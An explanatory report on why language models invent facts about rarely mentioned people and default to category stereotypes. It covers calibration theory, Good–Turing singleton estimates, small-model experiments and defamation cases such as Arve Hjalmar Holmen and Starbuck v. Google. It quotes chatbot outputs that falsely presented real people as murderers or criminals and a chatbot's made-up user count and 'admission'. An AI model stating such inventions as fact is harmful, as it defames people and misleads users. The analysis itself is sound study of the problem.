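# Why language models invent facts about rare names and fall back on stereotypes about little-documented groups

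## What a language model does with a name it barely knows

A large language model is a computer program trained on an enormous amount of text to continue a piece of writing. Such models run chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which answer questions fluently on almost any subject. When the model has almost no information about a subject, many of the answers are false. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Claude answered with an investment fund, the "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", whose initials do not match the letters. All three answers were wrong, and none of the chatbots replied that it did not know or asked where the letters came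 from.

Such an answer is usually called a hallucination. Models also give a second kind of answer about obscure subjects, based on the subject's category rather than on the individual. For example, a model asked for the native language of a little-known actor with an Italian-sounding name may well answer Italian, whatever language the actor grew up speaking. There are reasons to suspect that the two kinds of answer share a cause, although the first looks like a problem of accuracy and the second like one of bias.

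### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most common words are a single token, but an uncommon surname is split into several. In an example from *E-BERT* by Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), the language model BERT receives the surname of the French actor Jean Marais as two tokens, "Mara" and "is". A model may therefore have no single token that identifies a rarely mentioned person, only pieces that also appear in other people's names.

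The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. It learns to do this in pretraining, the first stage of training. Software compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually comes next in a text, then adjusts the model's parameters (the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output) to make that token more probable. No step checks whether a sentence is true. The model still learns facts because they help it predict the next token. For example, most texts continue "the capital of France is" with "Paris". But a great many people, places and customs appear in the training text only a few times, if at all. Researchers call these the long tail.

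In post-training, developers turn the text predictor into an assistant by training it further on example answers, ratings or rewards. At this stage they can encourage it to abstain from answering, for instance by saying "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

A separate procedure called decoding turns the probabilities into text. It chooses one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again for the next one. It can take the most probable token each time or draw one at random according to the probabilities. Either way, the result is a single answer whose wording may not show how widely the probability was spread, so a city with a probability of 0.30 can read just like one with 0.99.

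Calibration measures how closely probabilities match how often the answers are right. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* explains it with a weather forecast. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains in 30% of such cases. But a calibrated forecast can still be useless. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, a forecaster who announces 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model fresh from pretraining has to make errors on facts that follow no pattern, even if its training text contains no errors.

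### What to call these answers

A hallucination is a plausible statement by a model that is false or unsupported but presented as fact. Some writers prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for the false stories with which some patients fill gaps in memory, and *Confabulation* (2024) reviews their reasons. "Hallucination" ordinarily means a false perception, so it suggests that a chatbot has senses, or even consciousness. "Confabulation" avoids that suggestion, is more considerate of people with mental illness, and does not imply a wish to deceive. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, had already identified "hallucination" as a case where changing the metaphor could improve understanding. "Confabulation" is still a metaphor, though, and *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* finds the likeness mainly in behaviour. Patient and model both fill gaps and produce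 something coherent, but the model does so by predicting tokens and has no memories of a life that it could get wrong.

"Confabulation" is also a technical term, but papers define it differently. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, reserve it for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that starts off a random draw. For example, when asked what the drug sotorasib targets, the model sometimes gives the right protein variant, whose name ends in C, and sometimes a wrong one, ending in D, under identical instructions. They distinguish these errors from ones that a model repeats consistently because its training data contained them. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses nearly the opposite definition, calling an answer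 a confabulation if it stays wrong however the model is run, a pattern that the paper links to absent knowledge. Its other category, "semantic illusion", covers errors that occur even though the model has the relevant information.

These definitions classify some answers differently. If a model has no record of a person's birthplace and gives the same wrong city every time, the answer doesn't meet the first definition, because it never varies, but it does meet the second. A workable compromise is to define a confabulation as a hallucination that fills a gap in knowledge, and to treat changing details as a frequent but not necessary symptom.

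A stereotyped output describes an individual or group using traits common to the category, whether or not they are true of the case. Poerner and colleagues use an imaginary quiz to illustrate how such an answer can be true. Someone correctly gives French as the native language of Jean Marais, but Jean is a typical French name, so the answer may be a guess. Asked about Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name, the same person replies "Italian". BERT gave the same two answers. It also assigned Albanian to Orane Demazis and English to Annick Alane, who both spoke French. These mistakes cast doubt on the correct answer about Marais, since BERT could have guessed it from his name without any information about him.

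### An invented example

Suppose a user asks a model where Bohdan Vrzalík was born. The name looks Czech, and the training text contains nothing about him. Both the man and the numbers here are invented. The model's probabilities are 0.30 for Prague, 0.15 for Brno, 0.10 for Ostrava and 0.009 for each of fifty smaller towns. Together, the fifty towns have a probability of 0.45.

The model bases these probabilities on other people with names like Vrzalík's, whose birthplaces the training text did mention. The probabilities may describe those people very well, and if 30% of them were born in Prague, the model is well calibrated on that answer. But it still has no information about Vrzalík himself.

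If decoding takes the most probable answer, the result is Prague, every time. That is the stereotyped output: the Czech is from the Czech capital. If decoding draws at random, then in 45 cases out of 100 the answer is one of the small towns. A small town looks like the fruit of research, and a reader may well trust it more than Prague, since it seems an odd thing to make up. It is in fact the worse bet, with less than one chance in a hundred of being right. (The example leaves out abstention. A real assistant also gives some probability to "I don't know", and how much depends on its post-training.)

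For a famous name, by contrast, evidence about the person outweighs the general pattern for the category. Many texts mention that the novelist Milan Kundera was born in Brno, so the model might give Brno a probability of 0.97 as his birthplace, although Prague is twice as probable as Brno for Czech names in general.

Entropy, a standard measure of spread, puts a number on the difference. It is the average of log₂(1/*p*) over the possible answers, each weighted by its probability *p*:

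*H* = 0.30 log₂(1/0.30) + 0.15 log₂(1/0.15) + 0.10 log₂(1/0.10) + 50 × 0.009 log₂(1/0.009) ≈ 4.3 bits

That is as much uncertainty as a choice among twenty equally likely towns. For Kundera, the entropy is under half a bit, even if the remaining 0.03 of probability is spread evenly over the other 52 places.

The same quantity appears in a real experiment. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on biographies of invented people, each with a birthplace, a university, an employer and three other attributes. They measured how well the models predicted these attributes during training. Very early, the models learned how common each value was in the whole population. Their prediction error then stopped falling, exactly at the entropy of that distribution, which is the best any model can do without information about individuals. This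 plateau grew longer almost in proportion to the number of people. The models began to connect particular names with particular facts only after the plateau, so a model needs several encounters with a person to learn facts about them. However, the "category" in this experiment was everybody, since the names carried no hint of the attributes.

Zucchet and colleagues also found that once a model had begun to learn about individuals, it predicted wrong values for unseen names with too much confidence, instead of falling back on the population's spread. It was still less confident than it was for the people in its training data. A real model might therefore depart from the Czech example and give Vrzalík's birthplace as Ostrava with a probability of 0.60 because of an accidental resemblance between names.

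### The hypothesis, and some early evidence

The example suggests the hypothesis that when a language model lacks evidence about an individual, it answers with something typical of the individual's category. The answer is a stereotype if one value dominates the category, and a specific but probably false detail if the category holds many values. Invented facts and stereotypes would then come from the same process. If the hypothesis is wrong, we would expect answers about unknown names to bear little relation to what is typical of similar names, or errors to be just as common when the model has plenty of evidence about the individual.

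Poerner and colleagues tried to measure how far BERT relied on names. They took a benchmark of factual questions and removed those in which the name gave the answer away. BERT's score fell from 29.2% to 20.2%, while a variant given a vector for the person or thing instead of the name fell only from 29.1% to 28.2%. But most of BERT's loss, 6.9 of the 9 points, came from removing questions whose answer is part of the name, such as the maker of the Apple Watch. Removing questions with telltale personal names lowered the score by another 2.1 points. This second filter applied only to questions about languages, nationalities and places of birth or death, so the average over all questions understates its effect on those. Even so, the result is modest support, and it comes from an old model.

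Newer models certainly have the associations between names and nationalities that the hypothesis requires. Inoshita (2026), in *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names*, gave GPT-4.1-mini only personal names and a list of 99 nationalities. Its first choice was right 75.9% of the time, against 48.1% for the best of six conventional classifiers trained on the task. Its wrong answers tended to be nationalities from the right region. It is hard to say how much the model inferred from the names, since it may have recalled some of these people from its training text. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) has the model list famous people who share the name, such as the politician Kakuei Tanaka for "Tanaka", and predicts nationality by a vote among theirs. This shows one way a model could use people it knows to guess the nationality of someone it doesn't, but not that models do this unprompted.

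Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, came closer to a direct test because they controlled how strongly a category, in this case a surname, predicted a fact such as birthplace. They generated profiles of 20,000 invented people and trained small models on half of them. They set the strength of the link with a coefficient ρ. At ρ = 0 the surname was uninformative, and at ρ = 0.9 about nine people in ten had the birthplace that went with their surname. After training, the researchers changed the middle names of people in the training data to create names that matched none of the profiles, and asked the models for these new people's birthplaces. The higher ρ was, the more often the models gave the birthplace typical of the surname.

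A person with a new middle name is almost identical to a real entry, so the model may have copied that entry's birthplace without using the surname as such. A second version of the experiment partly addresses this concern. It used an existing model of 1.7 billion parameters and tested it on randomly generated people, and the pull towards the surname's typical answer again grew with ρ.

Wang and colleagues also trained models to reply "I don't know" about people absent from the training data. This worked less and less well as ρ rose, and models of 1 billion parameters did no better than models of 100 million. The same models also increasingly refused questions about people who were in the training data. A strong category apparently makes it harder for a model to distinguish the two groups. It also makes false answers more confident, and therefore harder to detect with methods that look for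 low confidence.

Their most interesting case from an existing benchmark does not quite fit the hypothesis. Asked which academic society the computer scientist Sarita Adve was elected to in 2020, the model answered the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body in computing. The correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The model seems to have answered from the category "computer scientist", a phrase that shares Wikipedia articles with the computing association far more than with the academy (an overlap score of 0.0785 against 0.0099). But Adve has a Wikipedia page, and Wang and colleagues think it highly likely that the model was trained on the correct fact, so the evidence was probably not missing. Adve's own name also overlaps more with the association than with the academy (0.0006 against 0.0002), so her profession may not be the whole explanation.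 At the least, "missing" in the hypothesis should probably read "missing or weak".

The nine cases below include real incidents, a theorem, controlled experiments and benchmarks. Each isolates one place where an answer can go wrong, such as the training text, the recognition of a name, or the search meant to supply what the model lacks. The hypothesis may hold in only some of these places.

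## Arve Hjalmar Holmen: a private citizen described as a murderer

In August 2024 Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man, asked ChatGPT, "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" Holmen is not a public figure, and nobody has ever accused him of a crime. ChatGPT answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder a third and been sentenced to 21 years in prison.

The Vienna privacy group noyb includes the whole answer in its *Complaint* (2025), which it filed on Holmen's behalf with Datatilsynet, the Norwegian data protection authority. The model invented the murders, but Holmen does come from Trondheim, as the answer stated, and he does have three sons. Unlike the made-up expansions of PGGB, this case raises the question of whether the model had a little real information about an obscure person and invented the rest.

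### The answer, sentence by sentence

The first of the answer's six sentences introduces a Norwegian "who gained attention due to a tragic event". The nationality is right, and the name alone would suggest it. The tragic event is false, and the other five sentences elaborate on it. The model may have produced a tragedy because most private people never appear in texts that explain who somebody is, and those who do have often committed a crime or suffered one. If the model fell back on a category, it may have been otherwise unknown Norwegians in the news, a group with a far larger share of murderers than the Norwegian population. This is a guess, since nobody outside OpenAI can inspect the probabilities that the model computed for this name.

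In the second sentence of its answer, ChatGPT claimed that Holmen's two young boys, aged 7 and 10, died in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. Any report of such a case would give the children's ages, the place and the month. Trondheim is correct. The complaint blacks out the real age difference between Holmen's sons but describes it as "eerily similar" to the one in the answer. In the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, Holmen says only that the gap was roughly right. He has three sons, so a random guess could match any of the three age gaps between them.

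The third sentence adds convictions for both murders and for the attempted murder of a third son. In the previous sentence, Holmen was the father of two boys. Perhaps the model had some trace of a third son and added him late. But reports of family murders often include a child who survived, so the model could have added a third son without any information about Holmen.

The next claim in ChatGPT's answer is that the case shocked the community and the nation and was widely covered in the media. That would fit almost any murder of children. It is also the easiest claim to check, because a widely covered case leaves articles behind. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen*, noyb searched newspaper archives and found nothing that connected Holmen's name with a murder.

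The 21-year prison term is the most predictable detail. It is the ordinary maximum in Norway, as the model correctly stated, and a Norwegian father who had killed two of his children could expect to receive it. The model evidently had accurate information about Norwegian law, which here only made a false story more believable. The answer's last sentence, about mental health and complicated families, is a moral that would fit any such case.

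### Where the correct details could have come from

The home town and the sons are harder to explain. A local newspaper or a sports club's website may have mentioned Holmen's family, and the model may have learned these details in pretraining. However, Zucchet and colleagues' small models needed several mentions of a person to learn such facts. A much larger model may need fewer, but it is still unlikely to have learned the details of a private man's family well.

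Chance could also have produced the matches. Trondheim is Norway's third-largest city and a natural setting for an invented Norwegian story. Suppose, as rough guesses, that a model sets one in ten such stories in Trondheim, that one in five involves three children, and that three children are all boys one time in eight. The probability of all three matches is then 1/10 × 1/5 × 1/8, or 1 in 400. If a roughly correct age gap has a probability of one third, the probability of all four is 1 in 1,200.

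That chance is small for a single question, but a great many people have asked chatbots about themselves, and a false story is much more likely to lead to a complaint if it includes accurate family details. Holmen and noyb also picked out the matches after reading the answer. If it had named the wrong town but the right profession, the profession would have seemed uncanny instead.

The matching details could also have come from earlier in the conversation. Holmen had made several searches that day, including one for his brother's name, and noyb told the BBC that they produced "multiple different stories that were all incorrect". It acknowledged that these searches could have influenced the answer about the children. A model continues the whole text of a chat, including earlier questions and replies, so a mention of Trondheim or of three boys could have carried over. noyb reports that ChatGPT's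 memory function was off, but this would exclude only material from other chats. The Decoder points out that noyb published a screenshot of the one answer, not the full conversation. If the earlier messages contained such details, they would explain the matches more easily than either training data or luck.

A fairly simple experiment would settle the matter. Someone would ask the August 2024 version of ChatGPT the question many times, each time in a fresh chat, and then do the same with invented Norwegian names. If Trondheim and three sons came up much more often for Holmen, the model had information about him. OpenAI might be able to run this test, but outsiders cannot, because they have neither that version of the model nor its training text, and noyb says that OpenAI does not reply to requests for access to personal data. The Decoder asked ChatGPT and four other chatbots the question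 and could not reproduce the murder story. noyb maintains that the story did appear in other users' accounts, but has shared no evidence.

### What noyb asked for

The complaint is based on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which also applies in Norway. The GDPR requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct errors without delay. noyb asked Datatilsynet to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and to fine-tune the model (train it further) until its answers about Holmen are accurate. It also asked Datatilsynet to temporarily restrict the use of his data and suggested a fine. Holmen had already complained to OpenAI himself and received a template reply.

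These remedies are poorly suited to the likely cause. If the model composed the murders from general patterns, it holds no record of them that OpenAI could delete. Training it to answer accurately would mean teaching it facts about a private man, who may not want that. OpenAI could instead train it to decline questions about Holmen, but this would not stop it from inventing facts about other little-known people.

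A disclaimer under the chat window warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information. In *AI hallucinations* (2025), noyb's lawyers argue that no such notice can release a company from a legal duty of accuracy. They also object to hiding false data instead of correcting it. In an earlier complaint, about a public figure's date of birth, OpenAI had replied that it could block the wrong date in answers to certain prompts but could not correct it. noyb holds that the GDPR covers data inside a system as much as data that users see.

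ChatGPT now searches the web when users ask about people, and it no longer calls Holmen a murderer. Daily Legal News (2025) reports that a couple of later searches for his name still brought up other false claims. Web search can also introduce new errors, as the case of Ashley MacIsaac will show.

No regulator has yet ruled on noyb's complaint. The group had argued that Norway should handle it because OpenAI's Irish office had no substantial power over ChatGPT's data processing. But Ireland's Data Protection Commission became the lead authority, according to a 30 June 2025 entry on noyb's case page. The page still lists the complaint as pending one year and eight months after filing.

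### A whistleblower and a lawsuit

Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had exposed a bribery scandal, but ChatGPT described him as one of the people convicted in it. His case differs from Holmen's because texts about the scandal contain his name. The model linked him to the right event but gave him the wrong role. Microsoft's Copilot made the same mistake with Martin Bernklau, a court reporter, presenting him as the perpetrator of crimes he had covered. Missing evidence about the individual doesn't fully explain such errors. Like the answer about Sarita Adve's academy, they suggest that a model can follow a common pattern even when its training text contains the truth. Here the pattern is that most people whose names appear beside a crime in the news are suspects or convicts.

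In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the model lacked information about a document. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. ChatGPT falsely said the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host and spokesperson for the foundation, of embezzling its money. Goldman notes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that the lawsuit was newer than the version of ChatGPT Riehl used. A lawsuit about a foundation could plausibly allege embezzlement and involve someone like Walters.

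Walters sued OpenAI in 2023. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes the case as apparently the first defamation suit over a chatbot's output. Judge Tracie Cason of the Gwinnett Superior Court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025. She found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output for fact. Riehl had seen ChatGPT invent things before, had been warned repeatedly, and established within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

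Cason also found that OpenAI was not at fault. Walters had argued that it was negligent to release a product known to hallucinate. She replied that this argument would make a developer liable for every error, however careful it had been, and that Walters had not shown what a more careful company would have done. As a public figure, he also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the claim was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Cason held that the company's warnings ruled out actual malice, according to *OpenAI Wins Defamation Case Over ChatGPT's Invented Allegations*. Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damages, and he could not get punitive damages because, as the ABA Journal reports, he had never asked for a correction or retraction.

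The court gave disclaimers considerable weight, and Goldman says that if they are enough to defeat liability, lawsuits of this kind are pointless. But Riehl was an unusually well-prepared reader. A neighbour or employer who looked up Holmen would have had less reason to be suspicious and no lawsuit to check the story against.

### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in October 2025 over 22 outputs of its AI products. The alleged falsehoods include sexual assaults, a criminal conviction from 2001, a shooting and the accusations of an ex-wife who does not exist. The claim that Starbuck took part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 appears four times on the list. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that a Meta chatbot had produced the same falsehood, and that Starbuck had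 sued over that too before dropping the case. Taking part in the riot is close to a stereotyped accusation against an American conservative activist, so its recurrence fits the hypothesis. The evidence is weak, however, because Starbuck chose which outputs to include, and Google's products may have picked up the claim from news about his suit against Meta.

On 24 July 2026 a Delaware judge denied Google's motion to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). At this stage she had to accept Starbuck's allegations as true and ask only whether he could conceivably win, so she did not find that Google had defamed anyone. She also did not decide whether an AI output can be defamatory, because Google had assumed for the purposes of the motion that it can. The case now goes to discovery, in which the two sides must exchange evidence.

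Starbuck will have to show that other people received the false claims. Holmen would face the same difficulty in a defamation suit, since nobody else is known to have read the answer about him at the time, but a data protection complaint does not depend on other readers. Part of Starbuck's evidence is a statement by Google's AI that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was relying on the word of a chatbot he called a habitual liar. Adams allowed the allegation because it might be true. The statement is still poor evidence, because a language model without access to usage records produces such a number in the same way as it produces a false birthplace. The chatbot's "admission" that Google had deliberately engineered it to harm Starbuck's reputation is doubtful for the same reason.

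Starbuck's warnings to Google may matter more. He complained publicly in December 2023, and Google's legal department received letters from him dated 31 July and 12 August 2025. The first of the 22 outputs dates from 14 August. Walters, by contrast, had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the output about him would probably be false. If Starbuck's letters identified the false claims and reached the people responsible, they could help him prove actual malice.

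Google also argued, citing *Walters*, that its disclaimers defeated the claim. Adams answered that Cason had ruled after discovery, with evidence of what the warnings contained and who had seen them. In Starbuck's case, the court did not yet know how the disclaimers were worded, how prominent they were, or whether the users who asked about him saw them.

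## Adam Kalai's birthday: why facts seen once lead to errors

On 11 May 2025 the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai and three colleagues asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday. They told it to give the day and month only if it knew them. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although Kalai's birthday is in autumn. The answers appear in OpenAI's September 2025 preprint, an early version of the *Nature* paper that includes the question about PGGB.

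The researchers also asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation. Each gave an invented title and a wrong year, and they named three different universities. The titles at least suit a machine-learning researcher, for example "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games". A Czech surname likewise makes Prague a sensible guess for a birthplace, but hardly any name makes a birthday in June more likely than one in October. If this report's hypothesis is right, a model without evidence of a birthday should therefore give a specific date that is nearly always wrong and often changes. Three answers are a tiny sample, though, and 1 January may have come up because people often enter it when they don't know a date.

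### Why a good predictor makes things up

The theory behind the birthday example began with Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024). Their example is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday because of its good reviews. A model that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" on a phone keyboard is predicting well, but if it writes whole sentences of this kind by itself, nearly all of them will be false, because nothing in its training text determines who ate what on Tuesday.

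A model can avoid such errors by always replying "I don't know" or by only repeating documents from an error-free training text, but it will then predict new text very poorly. A model that matched the true distribution of language exactly would predict perfectly and make no errors, but it would need an impossibly large amount of training text. The theory therefore has to show that a model makes errors if it learns to predict well from a limited amount of text.

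### From writing to judging

Kalai and colleagues do this by comparing writing with the easier task of judging whether a statement is valid. They divide all plausible texts into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors, and assume that the training text contains only valid ones.

They then define a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of its items are valid texts, which appear as often as they do in the training distribution. The other half are random errors, each equally likely. Any language model can take this test without further training, because it assigns a probability to every text. If the probability is above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, the text counts as valid, and otherwise as an error. (A model that wrote nothing but errors, all equally often, would give each of them exactly this probability.)

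Theorem 1 relates the share of errors in the model's own writing to the share of test items that it mislabels:

error rate ≥ 2 × mislabelling rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

The term |*V*|/|*E*| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of training text above the threshold and the share of the model's own output above it.

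The proof deals separately with the two ways to fail the test. In the first, the model accepts an error as valid because it gives that error a probability above the threshold of 1/|*E*|. All the errors together fill half of the test, so this one makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of it. The error is therefore more than twice as likely to appear in the model's own writing as in the test.

The model can also reject valid texts because it gives them too little probability. If such texts make up 40% of the training distribution, they make up 20% of the test, and the model mislabels all of them. If the model is calibrated, about 40% of its own output must also consist of low-probability texts. Valid texts can account for only a small part of that 40%, because there are at most |*V*| of them and none has a probability above 1/|*E*|. The rest must be errors, so the error rate is again about twice the mislabelling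 rate.

The version with questions works the same way, except that *V* and *E* contain the valid and wrong answers to a question. Suppose a person's birthday is missing from the training text, and a model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model labels every date as an error, including the right one, and mislabels half the test. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 2/364, or 99.5%. The 2 in 2/364 is the number of valid answers, which are the true date and "I don't know". The actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

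### Why pretraining leads to calibration

The theorem would be of little interest if δ were usually large, but Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes it small. If a model gave its high-probability texts too little probability overall, multiplying all their probabilities by the same factor, slightly above one, would improve its predictions. Pretraining keeps adjusting the parameters as long as it finds such improvements, and δ is the slope of the prediction error as that factor changes. A well-trained model should therefore have a δ near zero, provided it is flexible enough to make this adjustment.

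This is a weak form of calibration. A model that gave every text the same probability would have a δ of zero without having learned anything about language. The theorem requires only this weak form, which makes the argument stronger.

"Calibration" can also refer to how well a model's confidence in an answer matches its correctness. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, use it in this sense when they class confident hallucinations as a form of miscalibration. An answer can be miscalibrated in this sense even when the model's probabilities are calibrated in the sense of Kalai's theorem. For example, a model may correctly give 15 June a probability of 1/365 and then print "15-06" with no sign of doubt, so the reader sees far too much confidence.

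### Estimating what the training text lacks

To predict an error rate, we need to know how often questions concern facts that are missing from the training text. Alan Turing found a way to estimate this frequency, and the statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953.

If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies and 12 of them are the only ones of their species in the net, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is 12/100. This is because the last butterfly caught was a new species at that moment only if no other butterfly in the net shares its species. Any of the 100 could just as easily have come last, and 12 of them would then have been a new species. The estimate is of what statisticians call the missing mass, the total probability of everything that the sample does not contain.

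For language models, the singleton rate corresponds to the 12 lone butterflies. To calculate it, count the questions that the training data answers exactly once and divide by the number *N* of training examples. Somebody's birthday is a singleton if only one text, such as an obituary, gives it, whereas Einstein's is not because many texts mention it.

In the theory, a model may memorise every singleton and still make errors about facts it has never seen. The number of singletons only indicates how many such errors to expect. Real models do worse because they often fail to learn a fact from one mention, as the small models studied by Zucchet and colleagues did.

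### Theorem 3, with numbers

Theorem 3 covers what Kalai and colleagues call arbitrary facts. Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a list, and knowing the answer to one question doesn't help with any other. OpenAI compares this to sorting photographs of pets. With enough labelled examples, software learns to tell cats from dogs, but no number of examples will teach it to work out a pet's birthday from a photograph.

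Write sr for the singleton rate and *w* for the number of possible wrong answers (the smallest such number, if questions differ). With a probability of at least 99%, any method of training gives a model with

error rate ≥ sr − 2/*w* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Suppose that the training data contains 100 million examples about birthdays, that 20% of them are singletons, and that the model is perfectly calibrated. Each person has 364 wrong dates, so

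error rate ≥ 0.20 − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln 100,000,000)/10,000 − 0 ≈ 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 0.18

At least 18% of the model's answers are therefore wrong. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model need not do much worse. With the same numbers, their upper limit on the best method's error rate is about 20%, so the singleton rate alone is a good estimate of that error rate. The lower bound weakens quickly with less data. It falls to about 8% for a million examples, and for 10,000 the correction for sample size is 90 percentage points, which makes the bound useless.

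The 20% is a share of examples, and the share of people who appear only once can be much higher. Here, 20 million people appear once. If the other 80 million examples were about a million better-known people, then 20 out of every 21 people in the data would appear only once. The theorem also assumes that users ask about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. If they ask more often about their neighbours and themselves, as Holmen did, we should expect more errors than the formula gives.

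The proof of Theorem 3, which Kalai and colleagues give in a supplement, treats a birthday that is absent from the training data as if it were drawn at random after training, since it cannot have influenced the model. Say the model accepts 100 of the 365 dates as valid. It then wrongly rejects the true date with a probability of 265/365, and wrongly accepts a random false date with a probability of 100/365. These probabilities add up to one however many dates the model accepts, so on average it mislabels half of the test items about this person. Theorem 1 doubles that half, so the error rate is about as large as the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates.

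Adding more examples of "I don't know" to the training text is a limited remedy. Theorem 3 already allows for such replies and counts them all as valid. But a calibrated model abstains about as often as its training text does, and the author of an obituary knows when the person was born. The model therefore learns how often writers lack the answer, which has little to do with when the model itself lacks it.

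Suppose a model memorised every birthday in the example and answered "I don't know" about everyone else. It would never be wrong, but it would be badly calibrated, because it would give "I don't know" the 20% of probability that dates have in real text. Its δ would be about 0.20, which cancels the bound.

### Tests on small models

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, were the first to test this relationship in experiments. They began with bigram models, which choose each item in a sequence based only on the one before it. The training data contained 10,000 statements about films, each with an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They varied how often statements repeated to control the share that appeared exactly once. As this share rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

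For perfectly calibrated models, the theory would have required a rate near 100% at the top end. But miscalibration rose with the share of singletons, and the bound subtracts miscalibration, so the required rate was lower. The result therefore agrees with the theory but is not a sharp test of it. Miao and Kearns found that the exact slope varied with the type of model and data, and they claim only the general relationship.

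Some of the effect could also come from a loss of variety. More repetition in a training set of fixed size means fewer different films, so a bigram model has fewer ways to combine the wrong actor with the wrong director. Repeating the experiment with the number of different facts held constant would help test this.

Miao and Kearns also tried to reduce hallucination by making models less calibrated. In bigram models trained on 5,000 statements, giving extra weight to 312 of them, about 6%, halved the hallucination rate in some cases. The effect was greatest when singletons were common. They then fine-tuned four small, more modern language models on invented biographies. For T5-Small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucinations by about 40%.

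These reductions come from making the model more likely to repeat statements it has learned well. This helps when the model writes freely, which is how Miao and Kearns measured hallucination, but it would do little for a user asking about one obscure person. When they prompted T5-Small for particular facts, such as a named person's birthday, its accuracy stayed roughly level after the repetition, whereas ordinary training would have kept slowly improving it. In two versions of GPT-2, whose general design is closer to that of today's chatbots, repetition lowered hallucination by only 8–10%, and only when it came early in training. Late repetition made hallucination worse. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper for the journal that published it, though its mixed results hardly suggest bias toward their theory.

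### Invented references

Chatbots are notorious for citing books and articles that don't exist. The singleton rate doesn't explain this well. A published article usually appears in several places, such as its author's website and CV, library indexes and the reference lists of other articles, so few references should be singletons, and Theorem 3 gives no reason to expect many errors.

Kalai and colleagues reply that the theorem sets only a minimum, and that errors can have other causes, such as a model that represents the facts badly. A neural network stores titles less reliably than a database built from the same training text would. Kalai and Vempala had already noted that a model's parameters must encode much more than article titles, and saw this as a reason to let models query a database while generating text.

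Some other errors clearly come from a poor representation. According to OpenAI's preprint, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials when asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, which contains one. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K instead of as separate letters, so it can miscount even though the answer follows from a simple rule and no fact is missing. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that first spells the word out, counts correctly. Theorem 1 also applies to such mistakes, since a model that cannot distinguish right counts from wrong ones will also write wrong counts.

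For references, this answer is plausible but rather loose, because it makes the theory compatible with a high error rate that the theory didn't predict. I would first look at how many mentions a model needs. An article that appears five times is not a singleton, but five mentions may still be too few for a model to learn its title, authors and year together. Theorem 3 focuses on facts seen exactly once because it uses Turing's method of estimation, and there is no reason to expect real learning to change abruptly between one mention and two.

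### Facts that follow a pattern

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) criticizes Kalai and Vempala's framework for assuming that all statements absent from the training text are equally likely to be true. Because true statements are so rare among all possible ones, a model would have almost no chance of saying anything both new and true under this assumption. Scientists do better than that because some untested ideas are much more plausible than others.

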